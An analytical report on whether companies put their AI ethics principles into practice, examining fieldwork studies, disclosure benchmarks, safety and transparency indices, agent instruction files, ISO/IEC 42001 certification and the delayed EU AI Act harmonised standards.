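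Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, reject the idea of a gap between principles and practices. They argue that it implies the two are separate and unchanging, and that work runs only from principles to practices. In fieldwork with three startups, they found that principles and practices were intertwined, influenced each other and changed. However, all three startups were revising their principles at the time, so they were more likely than most to show principles and practices changing together.

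In *The Narrowing of Values*, Moats gives an example from fieldwork with Sonja Trifuljesko at a Finnish AI ethics startup. To put transparency into practice, the startup helped create public registers of the AI systems used by the cities of Helsinki and Amsterdam. Consultations with developers, officials and the public determined what the registers would include. By the end, "transparency" had come to mean that organisations report information about themselves. Moats sees some narrowing of this kind as inevitable, and it need not involve bad faith.

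Do-Ngoc and Carmel give the most detailed account of practitioners interpreting a principle differently. Their interviewees all wanted to stop exploitation but disagreed about what that required. One organisation ran a chatbot for possible victims and took privacy to mean leaving no trace that an abuser could find. The chatbot therefore had no user accounts, did not collect IP addresses, and had a quick-exit button. An investigator who worked with dark-web data took privacy to mean securing the data already collected, and otherwise wanted to use any trace that might reveal exploitation. Anyone measuring how far these two put the principle of privacy into practice would first have to decide whose definition to use.

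*Responsible AI (2026)* offers a third explanation: companies treat the tension between responsibility and business value as a trade-off they can settle once, when they need to keep managing it.

The danger of the second view is that if a principle means whatever emerges from the work, a company can never fail to follow it. The hiring company could run no tests at all and call the result fairness. Moats partly answers this by asking how easily a narrowed meaning can be reversed and whether it changes when outsiders complain. By that standard, the company's version of fairness would look poor if rejected applicants had no way to challenge it.

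The two sides disagree less about remedies than they appear to. Do-Ngoc and Carmel find that a concern can get lost at four points: people may not notice it, may decide something else matters more, may lack the means to act, or may build in a weakened or short-lived version. For people who lack the means, they recommend resources, authority and clear responsibilities, much as the first side would. Their distinctive contribution is about people who don't notice the concern. When they asked one interviewee whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, the interviewee had almost nothing to say. More time before release would not help someone who sees no problem to investigate.

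Researchers could test how much each explanation accounts for by asking teams to write down, before a project starts, what they take a principle to require. They could then give a randomly chosen half of the teams an owner for the principle, a metric, reserved time and the power to delay a release, and follow every team's design records and decisions for a year or two. If failed implementation is the main problem, the supported teams should end up close to what they wrote, and the others should fall short in ways they themselves recognise. If teams work out what a principle means by applying it, even the supported teams should change their first definitions, and teams from different professions should change them in different ways.

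When and how the definitions changed would also matter. A team that discovers an overlooked applicant need halfway through has learned what fairness involves. If a team narrows its definition only when meeting it becomes expensive, and always to something cheaper, it is giving up on fairness and calling the change "situated meaning". The people affected could judge the old and new definitions without knowing which came first.

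No study described here comes close to this design. Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on interviewees' accounts of their own decisions and did not observe the work or speak to survivors. Cools's interviews have a similar weakness, because an employee who describes a gap is also giving an opinion about what the principle should have meant. Moats and Trifuljesko watched a principle change over a long period, but in only one project.

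## What companies disclose about carrying out their principles

Interviews and observation can show how a company fails to carry out a principle, but researchers can study only a few companies this way. To compare hundreds or thousands, they score what companies publish, which is only indirect evidence of what those companies do.

### How researchers score disclosures

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government. One promise was to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse of a product. A company got one point if its public documents identified such a team and indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks, and zero otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company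 controlled the evidence used to score it.

Two members of Wang and colleagues' team scored every company separately, and the whole team then settled their disagreements. The two had agreed on 363 of 480 decisions, or 75.6%. The team calls this agreement substantial, but two people tossing coins would agree about half the time, so the scores depended a good deal on judgement. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises.

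A point is fairly weak evidence that a company follows its principles in practice, because it can describe a team whose advice is ignored. A zero is even harder to interpret. If the hiring software company scores zero on bias testing, it may not test, or it may keep the results private because its lawyers worry that rejected applicants would use them in court. The scorers may also have missed its description or found it too vague.

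Some secrecy is reasonable. A company that explains in detail how it guards its models may help a thief, and it may have no right to release information that it shares with a government. Only one of the White House promises was about public reporting. Wang and colleagues still think it fair to judge the companies on public evidence, because the companies made their promises publicly and say they support transparency. This is a sensible way to hold companies to account, but a low score can't establish that a company broke its promises.

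Asking whether a company has published an AI policy does not suit every company. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) cites the games company Nintendo as an example of a firm with no separate AI policy. Yet Nintendo publicly avoids building new generative AI tools into its game design. It would score below a competitor that used such tools everywhere and published a page of principles.

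### Two hundred technology companies

The World Benchmarking Alliance is a non-profit that ranks large companies on their social and environmental conduct. Its Digital Inclusion Benchmark covers 200 technology companies, including chip makers, telecoms operators and online platforms. In 2020 the alliance found that 14 of the 100 companies it then assessed had published AI principles. A year later, only one more of those 100 had done so. The number has since risen considerably.

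| Results | Public AI principles | AI governance | Human rights impact assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 33 | Not given | Not given |
| September 2023 | 52 | 19 | 6 |
| September 2024 | 71 | 41 | 16 |
| January 2026 | 77 | 24 | 0 |

Only the first column of figures is close to a consistent series, and its starting figure is weak because the alliance does not state how many companies it had assessed when it counted 33 in 2021. Only 15 of the 33 were among the original 100 companies, so the alliance must have added the other 18 after that first group. Part of the rise to 52 may therefore reflect a larger sample.

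The January 2026 total of 77 companies doesn't match the number of new publishers. The World Benchmarking Alliance reports in *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* that nine companies published principles for the first time in 2025, compared with 19 in 2024. The 2024 figure fits the totals, because 52 plus 19 is 71, but 71 plus nine is 80, and the alliance doesn't explain the difference. At least three companies must have dropped out of the count. They may have withdrawn their principles, left the list of 200 (after a merger, for example), or failed a stricter test. Only withdrawals would be evidence that companies are retreating from their principles.

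The alliance describes the fall from 19 new publishers in 2024 to nine in 2025 as a slowdown. The smaller number of companies left to publish explains little of the fall, because the share of companies without principles that published some also dropped, from about 13% to about 7%. The remaining companies may be harder to persuade. Some chip makers, for instance, told investors that they don't need a commitment on AI ethics because their use of AI is limited.

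The apparent drop in governance, from 41 companies to 24, is probably due to a change in what was measured. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *New data on ethical AI to ring in the Global Digital Compact* (2024) counted 41 companies with a relevant structure, such as an ethics committee. The 24 are companies that explained how they govern AI internally. A company can mention a committee in its annual report without explaining what the committee does. The alliance warned in 2024 that forming a committee does not guarantee responsible choices, and that researchers needed to separate effective structures from those that exist only on paper.

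The counts for human rights impact assessments, which study how a product or activity affects the rights of particular groups of people, also call for caution. The counts of six and 16 predate stricter criteria, so the latest count of zero does not mean that 16 companies stopped doing assessments. In the latest results, the alliance looked for comprehensive assessments of the AI systems that a company develops, buys or uses. It objected that even companies claiming to do suitable assessments rarely disclosed the scope, the groups affected, the AI functions covered or the results.

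Microsoft came closest to disclosing a comprehensive assessment. Some of its shareholders worried that government agencies were using its products to commit human rights abuses, particularly against Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour. Microsoft hired the law firm Foley Hoag to investigate and published the scope, method, findings and recommendations. The alliance praises this work but does not count it as comprehensive, presumably because it covered technology licensed to law enforcement rather than all of Microsoft's AI. The alliance therefore overstates its finding when it writes, at the top of the same article, that none of the companies discloses the results of such assessments.

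In 2023, 31 of the 52 companies with AI principles mentioned human rights in them. By 2024, 38 of 71 did, so mentions of human rights grew more slowly than the number of companies with principles. The number of companies that disclosed how they carry out their principles rose faster, from eight to 29, but more than half of those with principles still did not disclose this.

The series may not continue in this form. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026) moves responsible AI into a broader assessment framework, mainly under its social heading. Anyone comparing future results with these will first need to check whether the criteria have changed.

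### Whether investors persuaded companies to publish

In addition to collecting data, the World Benchmarking Alliance launched a campaign in September 2022 in which 32 investors, together managing $6.9 trillion, pressed 44 technology companies to publish AI principles. Within a year and a half, 19 of the 44 had done so for the first time. According to the alliance, some companies said privately that the investors had prompted or sped up their decision.

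That testimony is some evidence, because a company has little reason to invent it, though it might want to please its shareholders. But OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the campaign began, which gave technology companies another reason to state their position on AI. Some of the 19 would surely have published principles without a letter from an investor.

The alliance reports a correlation between being a target and publishing principles, but gives no rate for the other companies for comparison. Its totals allow a rough estimate. If the 33 companies counted in 2021 already had principles and none of the 44 targets did, 123 of the 200 companies had neither principles nor investors pressing them for some. By September 2024, the number of companies with principles had risen by 38, to 71. If 19 of the 38 were targets, the other 19 came from the 123, so about 15% of that group would have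 published principles, compared with 43% of the targets.

The estimate is crude, but a gap of this size is encouraging for the campaign because most of the flaws understate its effect. For example, the investors widened their list in February 2024, so some of the other 19 companies had probably come under pressure too.

The estimated gap could still be misleading if the investors picked companies that were likely to publish anyway, such as those already facing questions about AI. They could have ruled this out by listing 88 companies without principles, writing to a randomly chosen half, and writing to the rest 18 months later. Random selection would have made the two halves similar, and ChatGPT would have affected both. With 44 companies in each half, a true gap as large as the one estimated here would probably have shown up. The investors would have given up little, since they would still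 have written to every company within 18 months.

Talking to the investors may make a company more likely to publish AI principles, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Analog Devices, a chip maker, and MTN, a South African telecoms operator, both published principles in 2025 after not replying to the investors. The chip companies ASML and TSMC and the ride-hailing company Uber talked to the investors but had published no principles by January 2026.

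The campaign has grown to 64 investors with $11.3 trillion in assets. By November 2025, 52 of the 76 companies they approached had replied in some way and 31 had agreed to a meeting. Of the world's five largest technology companies, only Microsoft was actively engaging with them. Since 2024 the investors have asked about governance, implementation and impact assessments as well as principles, because the alliance accepts that principles are "safe" to disclose.

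These conversations can bring out details that a scorer would miss. The German software company SAP, for example, requires an ethics assessment for every AI project and reviewed about 1,500 cases in recent years. SAP says it turns down projects that fail its standards. The number it turned down or changed would be much better evidence than the number it reviewed, since a committee can review 1,500 projects and approve them all.

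### Nearly 3,000 companies across the economy

Most companies that use AI are not technology companies. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, from banking to mining. The foundation, the charitable arm of the information company Thomson Reuters, based its questions on UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics. In choosing companies, it favoured large employers and industries where AI poses greater risks to workers.

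A language model read each company's public documents and filled in an answer only where the text was explicit. Unclear passages counted as "insufficient information". Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. This is an efficient way to cover so many firms, but it can miss practices that companies don't state plainly. A bank that describes its controls in technical language, without the expected terms, could appear to have none.

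The main results show much more strategy than machinery:

- 43.7% of the companies publicly describe an AI strategy
- 40% report that a board or committee oversees AI
- 31% have a team or other resource for AI governance
- 15.4% say they can trace an AI system's ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation
- 12.4% report a policy to ensure that a person oversees AI systems
- 2.7% report a formal register of their AI models

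A company without a register may struggle to do anything else on the list properly, because it can't check systems it has lost track of. But a register is an internal tool that few outsiders would expect to read about, so the result is less damning than it looks.

The share of companies that commit to a governance framework is less certain. The UN Innovation Network's launch notice, *Responsible AI in practice*, puts it at one in ten. The full study gives 13% in its key statistics and 28.7% in a chart. The 28.7% is almost certainly a mistake, because the text beside it puts the share without a commitment at nearly nine in ten, and 28.7% appears elsewhere as the figure for something different. The 13% also fits another result, that about 27% of the companies with an AI strategy commit to a framework.

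The share of companies that name a framework, 13%, overstates voluntary adoption because 53% of them name the EU AI Act, which is a law. Only 12% of them name the NIST framework and 10% name ISO/IEC standards, so each appears in the public documents of fewer than 2% of all the companies. In the communications sector, 34% of companies have made commitments, compared with 3% in energy. About 60% of companies worth at least $50 billion have an AI strategy, compared with 33% of those worth less than $2 billion, though part of this gap may arise because large companies employ more people to write disclosures.

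The study's most quoted result is that 72% of the companies "do not report conducting" AI impact assessments. Katie Fowler, who directs the foundation's work on responsible business, summarised this more strongly in *The human cost of the AI governance gap*, writing that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments". Her version does not follow from the data, because a company may assess its systems and publish nothing. The researchers had deliberately recorded missing information without assuming that the practice was absent.

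Companies most often report data protection assessments (18%), followed by privacy (14.5%), human rights (7%) and ethical assessments (5%). The publishers are inconsistent about whether these are shares of all the companies or only of the 836 that report any assessment. They are more likely shares of all the companies, because otherwise the listed types would leave out a large part of the 836. That would mean roughly 200 companies report a human rights assessment.

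This seems to contradict the World Benchmarking Alliance, which found no comprehensive human rights assessment among 200 technology companies. The results probably differ mainly because the thresholds do. The foundation counted a clear statement that a company does such assessments, while the alliance wanted to see what the assessment covered, which is far more useful to a rejected applicant. If the hiring company wrote only "we assess the human rights impact of our products", it would meet the foundation's threshold but not the alliance's.

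Few companies say they have a dedicated channel for applicants or workers to complain about AI. Fowler reports that 2% indicated having one for workers, although many have a general complaints mechanism that might accept such complaints. Another 14% have published policies to limit AI's harm to workers.

### Promises to the White House

Wang and colleagues compared companies with their own promises, whereas general surveys use the same questions for every company, whatever it has promised. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the White House's wording, and gathered what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

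OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53% in the final results table, although the abstract of the conference version, by Wang and colleagues, gives 54%. Averages varied a great deal between the commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
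| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Using AI for major social problems | 35% |
| Testing by simulated attack | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The two average scores for protecting weights differ because of one company, the data analysis company Palantir. It has full marks in the results table, which produces an average of 23%. In the introduction it is one of 11 companies with zero, which produces the 17% in the abstract. The 17% figure is more likely to be right, since there are also 11 zeros and no full marks in the discussion of the results.

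Both figures are low, but secrecy is easier to justify for security than for other topics. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could weaken it, but they argue that for each of the three criteria, at least one company met it publicly, so the others could probably disclose something too. Anthropic, for example, says it has a programme to detect threats from its own staff, which tells a potential thief little.

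The high score for marking AI-generated content is also misleading. Half of the 16 companies make no models that produce sound or images, and they automatically received full marks. The other eight still averaged 84%. On weight security, however, companies that largely do not develop models could score zero, even though the promise hardly applied to them. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for asking companies with very different businesses to make the same promises, but those differences also distort their own averages.

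Eight companies scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. These scores are harder to excuse, because a reward scheme works only if people know about it, so a company with a good one has good reason to advertise it. Salesforce had cited its existing scheme as evidence that it was keeping this promise, but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

Wang and colleagues awarded some points generously. Meta received one for protecting children because it works with two organisations that fight child sexual abuse, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual abuse material. The White House had never defined what protecting children required, so the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. This treats companies consistently, but it means that a company can score highly while also acting against the aims of its commitments.

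The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced AI, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories also scored much higher than the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were closer to what the first group already did. If so, high scores are poor evidence that the promises changed anything. To find out, a researcher would need to score the same companies on documents from before July 2023.

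Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making such promises publish a report six months later on what they did about each one. Anthropic already has a similar web page covering all its voluntary commitments. A report like this would make a score of zero much easier to interpret, though it would not prove that the company's account is true.

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large economies, agreed a code of conduct through its Hiroshima process, with 11 commitments for developers of advanced AI. Companies do not sign the code as they signed the White House commitments, but since 2025 the OECD has published their answers to a common questionnaire about how they follow it. Common questions make the answers easier to compare and omissions easier to notice. But the companies still write the answers themselves, a basic weakness that these reports share with other disclosures. The code also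 has a low profile outside the industry. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO included the Hiroshima process among the frameworks a company could name, and companies named it less often than the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and the ISO/IEC standards.

### Transparency and safety indices

Two regular indices cover the companies that build foundation models, the large general models that other products depend on. One measures how much the companies disclose, and the other reports experts' judgments of whether their safety practices are good enough.

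The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about building their models, the models themselves and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and what happens after release.

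The fall of 18 points compares scores based on different questions and different sets of companies. Xiong and colleagues added questions on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor them. They also assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports large falls for some companies, including Meta (from 60 to 31) and Mistral (from 55 to 18), but the harder questions affected their scores too. Scoring the 2025 documents on the 2024 questions would show how much of the decline was real.

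Participation may also affect the scores. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports and six, including Mistral and Anthropic, whose reports the Stanford team had to prepare. A company that writes its own report can point to evidence that an outsider might miss. But participation can't fully explain the scores, since Meta submitted a report and its score still halved.

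A company's customers may affect how much it discloses. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four companies that sell only to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they build their models. Business buyers often question a supplier before signing a contract, so these companies may already have the answers ready. Four companies are too few to confirm this, and Stanford HAI attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to value transparency.

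The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, publishes the other index. A panel of outside experts grades the companies using public information and a voluntary company survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies took part in the survey for the first time in December 2025. The survey lets companies explain things they have not published, although the experts still rely on the companies' own accounts.

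None of the nine companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) scored above a C+. The top three were Anthropic with 2.66 out of 4.3, OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France failed. The index notes that Mistral came last although the EU leads in regulating AI safety.

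The grades by subject are more informative than the overall ones. The Future of Life Institute's summary, *AI Safety Index* (2026), gives a top grade of B+ for sharing information. The top grade for "existential safety", which concerns plans for controlling future AI that could threaten humanity, is a D+, and six companies got an F. Companies can thus be fairly open about practices that the experts consider inadequate.

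Disclosure also helps outsiders notice when companies go back on their commitments. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Outsiders could notice this because the companies had put the original commitments in writing. A company that had never promised to pause might have attracted less criticism.

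Expert grades reflect the experts' own views of what matters, and a panel less worried about existential risk might rank the companies differently. But experts can take account of quality, which a count of yes-or-no answers cannot. Publishing scores may also help campaigners. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen, based on interviews and internal documents, which found that campaigners could make good use of the results of an older index of technology companies' respect for users' rights. Any effect on the companies' conduct would need separate study.

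### Instructions in working files

All of this evidence comes from documents that companies write partly to make a good impression. Instruction files for AI coding agents are different, because developers write them to get work done. The files are public, but AI agents are their main readers, so developers have less reason to use them to improve a project's reputation. In the October 2026 study of such files, Gao found statements related to ethics in 61.5% of the software projects.

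Two language models sorted the files, and human checks suggested that about 15% of the files they flagged were irrelevant and that they missed about 11% of the relevant ones. These errors nearly cancel out, so the overall totals are about right. A larger uncertainty is why developers wrote the instructions. Gao counted any instruction whose content matched one of the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles, so a rule against publishing passwords counts under privacy and security even if the developer thought of it as ordinary good practice.

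The instructions are much more specific than most published principles. Accountability usually means that the agent must stop and ask a person before it acts, as in 60% of the 95 accountability files Gao studied closely. Only 16% call for human review of the finished work. Transparency often means that the agent must explain its changes, report failures and avoid calling untested code finished. One project limits an agent to ten proposed changes a day for each person running it, so that human reviewers can keep up.

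Fairness changes the most between public guidelines, where it is largely about bias and discrimination, and the files, where it is about translating on-screen text and making software usable for people with disabilities. None of the 93 fairness files that Gao studied mentions discrimination. If the hiring company's files were like these, its agent might add labels for blind applicants but never compare how the software ranks men and women. The sample covers all kinds of software, much of which doesn't rank people, so the absence is less alarming than it would be in hiring tools alone.

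Some developers also use the files to hide AI's contributions, which a public policy might promise to disclose. Of 15 files that deal with crediting AI, six tell the agent to remove the credit.

Nearly all the instructions are in ordinary prose, which an agent can overlook or misread. Developers can also write settings that block an action automatically, even if the agent ignores the rule, but settings and similar technical files make up only 1.4% of the files with ethical content. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the models could miss a rule written as code. One such file blocks a command that discards unsaved work, and the developer explains in a note that the command had "caused work loss multiple times".

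## What certification to an AI standard shows

Unlike a disclosure, which a company writes itself, a certificate requires an outside auditor to read the company's records and question its staff. For ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor examines how the company manages its work on AI, but buyers can easily mistake the certificate for a judgment of its products.

### How an auditor examines a company

If the hiring software company wants a certificate, it first proposes a scope, a short statement of the activities, offices and AI systems that the audit will cover. It also finishes its statement of applicability, which gives its reasons for adopting or leaving out each of the standard's 38 controls.

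KPMG (2025) divides the next steps into a documentation audit, an implementation audit and two surveillance audits. In the documentation audit, the auditor reads the AI policy, the risk and impact assessments and the results of the company's internal audits. A company that has never audited itself has to do so before going further.

In the implementation audit, the auditor checks whether people do what the documents describe. The auditor might ask the product manager to say who can delay a release, then ask an engineer to show the bias test for a particular version of the ranking software. If the manager and the engineer describe different procedures, the auditor will ask why.

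Auditors don't have time to check every record, so they take samples. Suppose a company made 40 releases last year and skipped its own bias test on four of them. An auditor who picks five releases at random has a 57% chance of missing all four.

Auditors grade the problems they find as major or minor nonconformities. A major one casts doubt on whether the management system works, for example because nobody carries out the risk assessments that the procedure describes. A minor one is an isolated lapse, such as a missing record. The certifier (the firm that employs the auditor) withholds the certificate until the company has corrected any major nonconformities, but it can accept a plan for correcting minor ones. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.

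A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns each year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system, and carries out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the company lets its procedures lapse.

### What an auditor can refuse to certify

An auditor can refuse to certify a company that has no AI policy, has nobody responsible for its AI risks, or has left out a control without giving a reason. The auditor can also object if the hiring company's impact assessment never mentions job applicants, or if its engineers ignore the written procedure for bias tests. A company that has a fairness principle but has assigned nobody to carry it out should therefore fail.

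The audit does not assess whether the software is fair. The auditor does not run test job applications through it, and the standard sets no limit on the gap between groups. Suppose the company decides that women must reach the shortlist at no less than half the rate of men, writes down its reasons, tests every release and finds that women are shortlisted at 55% of the men's rate. The auditor could ask how the company reconciled such a low threshold with its impact assessment, but the standard gives no minimum to compare it with. If the company has documented its reasoning and carried out the tests, it will probably get its certificate.

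The same limit applies to safety. A developer of large language models can keep good risk records and still release a model that gives dangerous advice.

### How a narrow scope limits a certificate

The assurance a certificate gives depends heavily on its scope. For example, the certificate that Auditdata (2026), a Danish software company, has put online covers the use of AI "to support software development, operation, and continual improvement of products", in consulting services and in internal processes. This mainly describes how the company itself uses AI. A customer who wanted assurance about an AI feature in one of the products would have to ask whether the audit had covered it.

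The certificate states that it does not authorise the company to label products. It refers to version 2 of the statement of applicability, dated 12 March 2026. A reader needs that statement to know which controls the company adopted. The certifier made its decision on 9 April 2026, a week after the on-site audit ended, and must return within a year.

A less scrupulous hiring company could seek a certificate that covers only the chatbot that answers customers' questions about invoices, then print "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on the page that advertises its ranking software. The certificate would be genuine, but no auditor would have examined the ranking software. An employer can guard against this by reading the scope on the certificate and asking for the statement of applicability.

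### How many organisations hold a certificate

ISO does not keep an official worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry compilations showing about 350 certified organisations in mid-2026. Explore Agentic, an online glossary, lists roughly 16 certified AI companies in mid-2025 and more than 100 certificates by late January 2026. These sources are weak and may not count the same thing, but their figures point to rapid growth from almost nothing.

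ISO's annual survey is the usual source on how certificates are spread across countries and industries, but the 16 standards in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) do not include ISO/IEC 42001. They include ISO 14001, the environmental standard, with 676,232 certificates, and ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, with 96,709. If the estimate of 350 ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is about right, there are about 1,900 ISO 14001 certificates for each of them.

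Many more organisations are interested in ISO/IEC 42001 than are certified to it. In a survey by BSI, the British standards body, 26% of organisations said they were taking steps to align with the standard, though "taking steps" can mean very little and BSI also sells certification. Explore Agentic reports that regulated industries and European purchasers now routinely ask suppliers about certification, which may increase the number of certificates.

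AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* (2026) lists Anthropic as a holder of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since January 2025, followed by IBM Granite, the software company UiPath and Changi Airport in Singapore. Granite is IBM's family of language models. The certificate can cover how IBM manages work on those models, but it does not certify the models themselves.

The number of certificates cannot show whether certified companies do less harm. Most of these companies seem to have been certified since mid-2025, so researchers have had very little time to compare the companies' conduct before and after certification.

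### Rules for the auditors

The company pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason not to be too strict. Accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States, are supposed to limit this problem by checking certifiers. According to DQS, an accredited certifier, accreditation confirms that a certifier meets set criteria for "competence, impartiality, and consistent auditing practices". The IAF, an international association of accreditation bodies, runs a database called CertSearch where anyone can check whether an accredited certificate is valid. Accreditation is not compulsory, so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's name as well as the certifier's.

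All certifiers of management systems work under a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. It contains little about AI, and an auditor who has spent a career on factory quality systems may not notice that a bias test is meaningless. ISO (2025) therefore published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, which adds requirements for firms that certify to ISO/IEC 42001. According to *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from Estonia's standards body, EVS, the new standard addresses the particular difficulties AI raises in ethics, data quality, risk and transparency. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that auditors need specific competence criteria because the certification market is new.

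Companies certified before July 2025, including Anthropic, got their first certificates without these rules. AI Governance Handbook dates credible certification from the second half of 2025. That gives the new standard a lot of credit, because a rule about what auditors must know does not show how well they audit. A better test of certifiers would be to send several to the same company, with known faults planted in its records, and count the faults each one finds.

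### Certifying products instead

In IEEE's certification programme, CertifAIEd, assessors instead examine a particular AI product or service against criteria on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. This is much more relevant to a rejected applicant, because an assessor has to look at the ranking software itself.

Product certification can go out of date. If the hiring company retrains its model every month, an assessment of the March version is poor evidence about the one in use in September. NovelVista argues for management systems because models, data, suppliers and uses all change after an audit. A careful employer would want both an assessment of the product and evidence that the company repeats the important tests whenever it changes something.

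### How a voluntary standard gains legal force in the EU

The EU AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. These are European standards that the Commission requests in support of a law. Once the Commission approves one and lists it in the Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it is then up to the authorities to prove that the company does not comply.

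The standard remains voluntary. A company can meet the law another way, but it has to show that its own method is good enough, and most companies will probably prefer the listed standard.

Each listed standard has an annex that matches its clauses to provisions of the Act, and the presumption covers only those provisions. An authority can still rebut the presumption with evidence. The Act also lets providers of most high-risk systems of this kind, including hiring software, assess their own conformity without an outside auditor.

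Only one AI standard is known to have reached this stage. EN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of companies providing high-risk AI. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October 2026. The standard deals with governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, so it changes less for job applicants than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests when it says the standard "changes everything".

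The standards that deal more directly with what a system does were further behind. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, listed drafts on risk management, data quality, bias, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as still under development in July 2026. By then the European committee had published 18 documents, but many are technical reports or cover other matters, such as the competence of professional AI ethicists.

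### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not give the presumption

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not a recognised way to satisfy Article 17, although both concern management systems. The European Commission has not listed the standard. It assessed the standard and found "foundational differences" from the Act in the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation pursue its own objectives for AI responsibly, whereas Article 17 requires a system that keeps each high-risk product in line with the law.

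The hiring company could reuse much of its work, including its logs, test records and list of responsible staff, but it would still have to check them against EN 18286 or the Act itself. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Commission's AI Office had indicated by May 2024 that the ISO/IEC standard did not fully fit the Act, so companies that sought certificates after that had some warning.

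### Why the standards were late

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The Act did not appear in the Official Journal until July 2024, so the experts spent more than a year writing standards for a law that was not final. In April 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the work would probably run into 2026. A new request moved the deadline to August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to apply.

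A presentation published by the Council of the EU cites technical complexity and the lack of any earlier standards of this kind as causes. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* adds disputes among the hundreds of experts over working methods, participation and governance. About a dozen officials who reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 also found fault with the level of technical detail, the scope of individual standards and how the standards fitted together. These explanations are compatible, and the long argument over the meaning of risk is an example of all of them.

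CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures from October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts so that the standards would be ready by the end of 2026. This was a sensible way to save time, but it left the final drafting to fewer people on a committee that critics already considered too closed.

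Lawmakers eventually postponed parts of the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends it, cites the delayed standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Private committees had missed their deadlines for writing these voluntary documents. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, puts the postponement at 16 months for uses on the Act's own high-risk list, such as hiring, so job applicants will wait until December 2027 for binding protection. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the delay is 12 months, to August 2028.

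### Whether technical committees should decide questions of rights

Some critics object that standards bodies should not deal with fundamental rights at all. Testing cannot settle how much worse a hiring system should be allowed to treat older applicants, the way it can settle the strength of a steel beam. In a democracy, they argue, that judgement belongs to elected lawmakers and the courts. If a private committee makes it and the Commission lists the resulting standard, the committee's choice gains legal weight, and the burden of proof shifts to anyone who disagrees.

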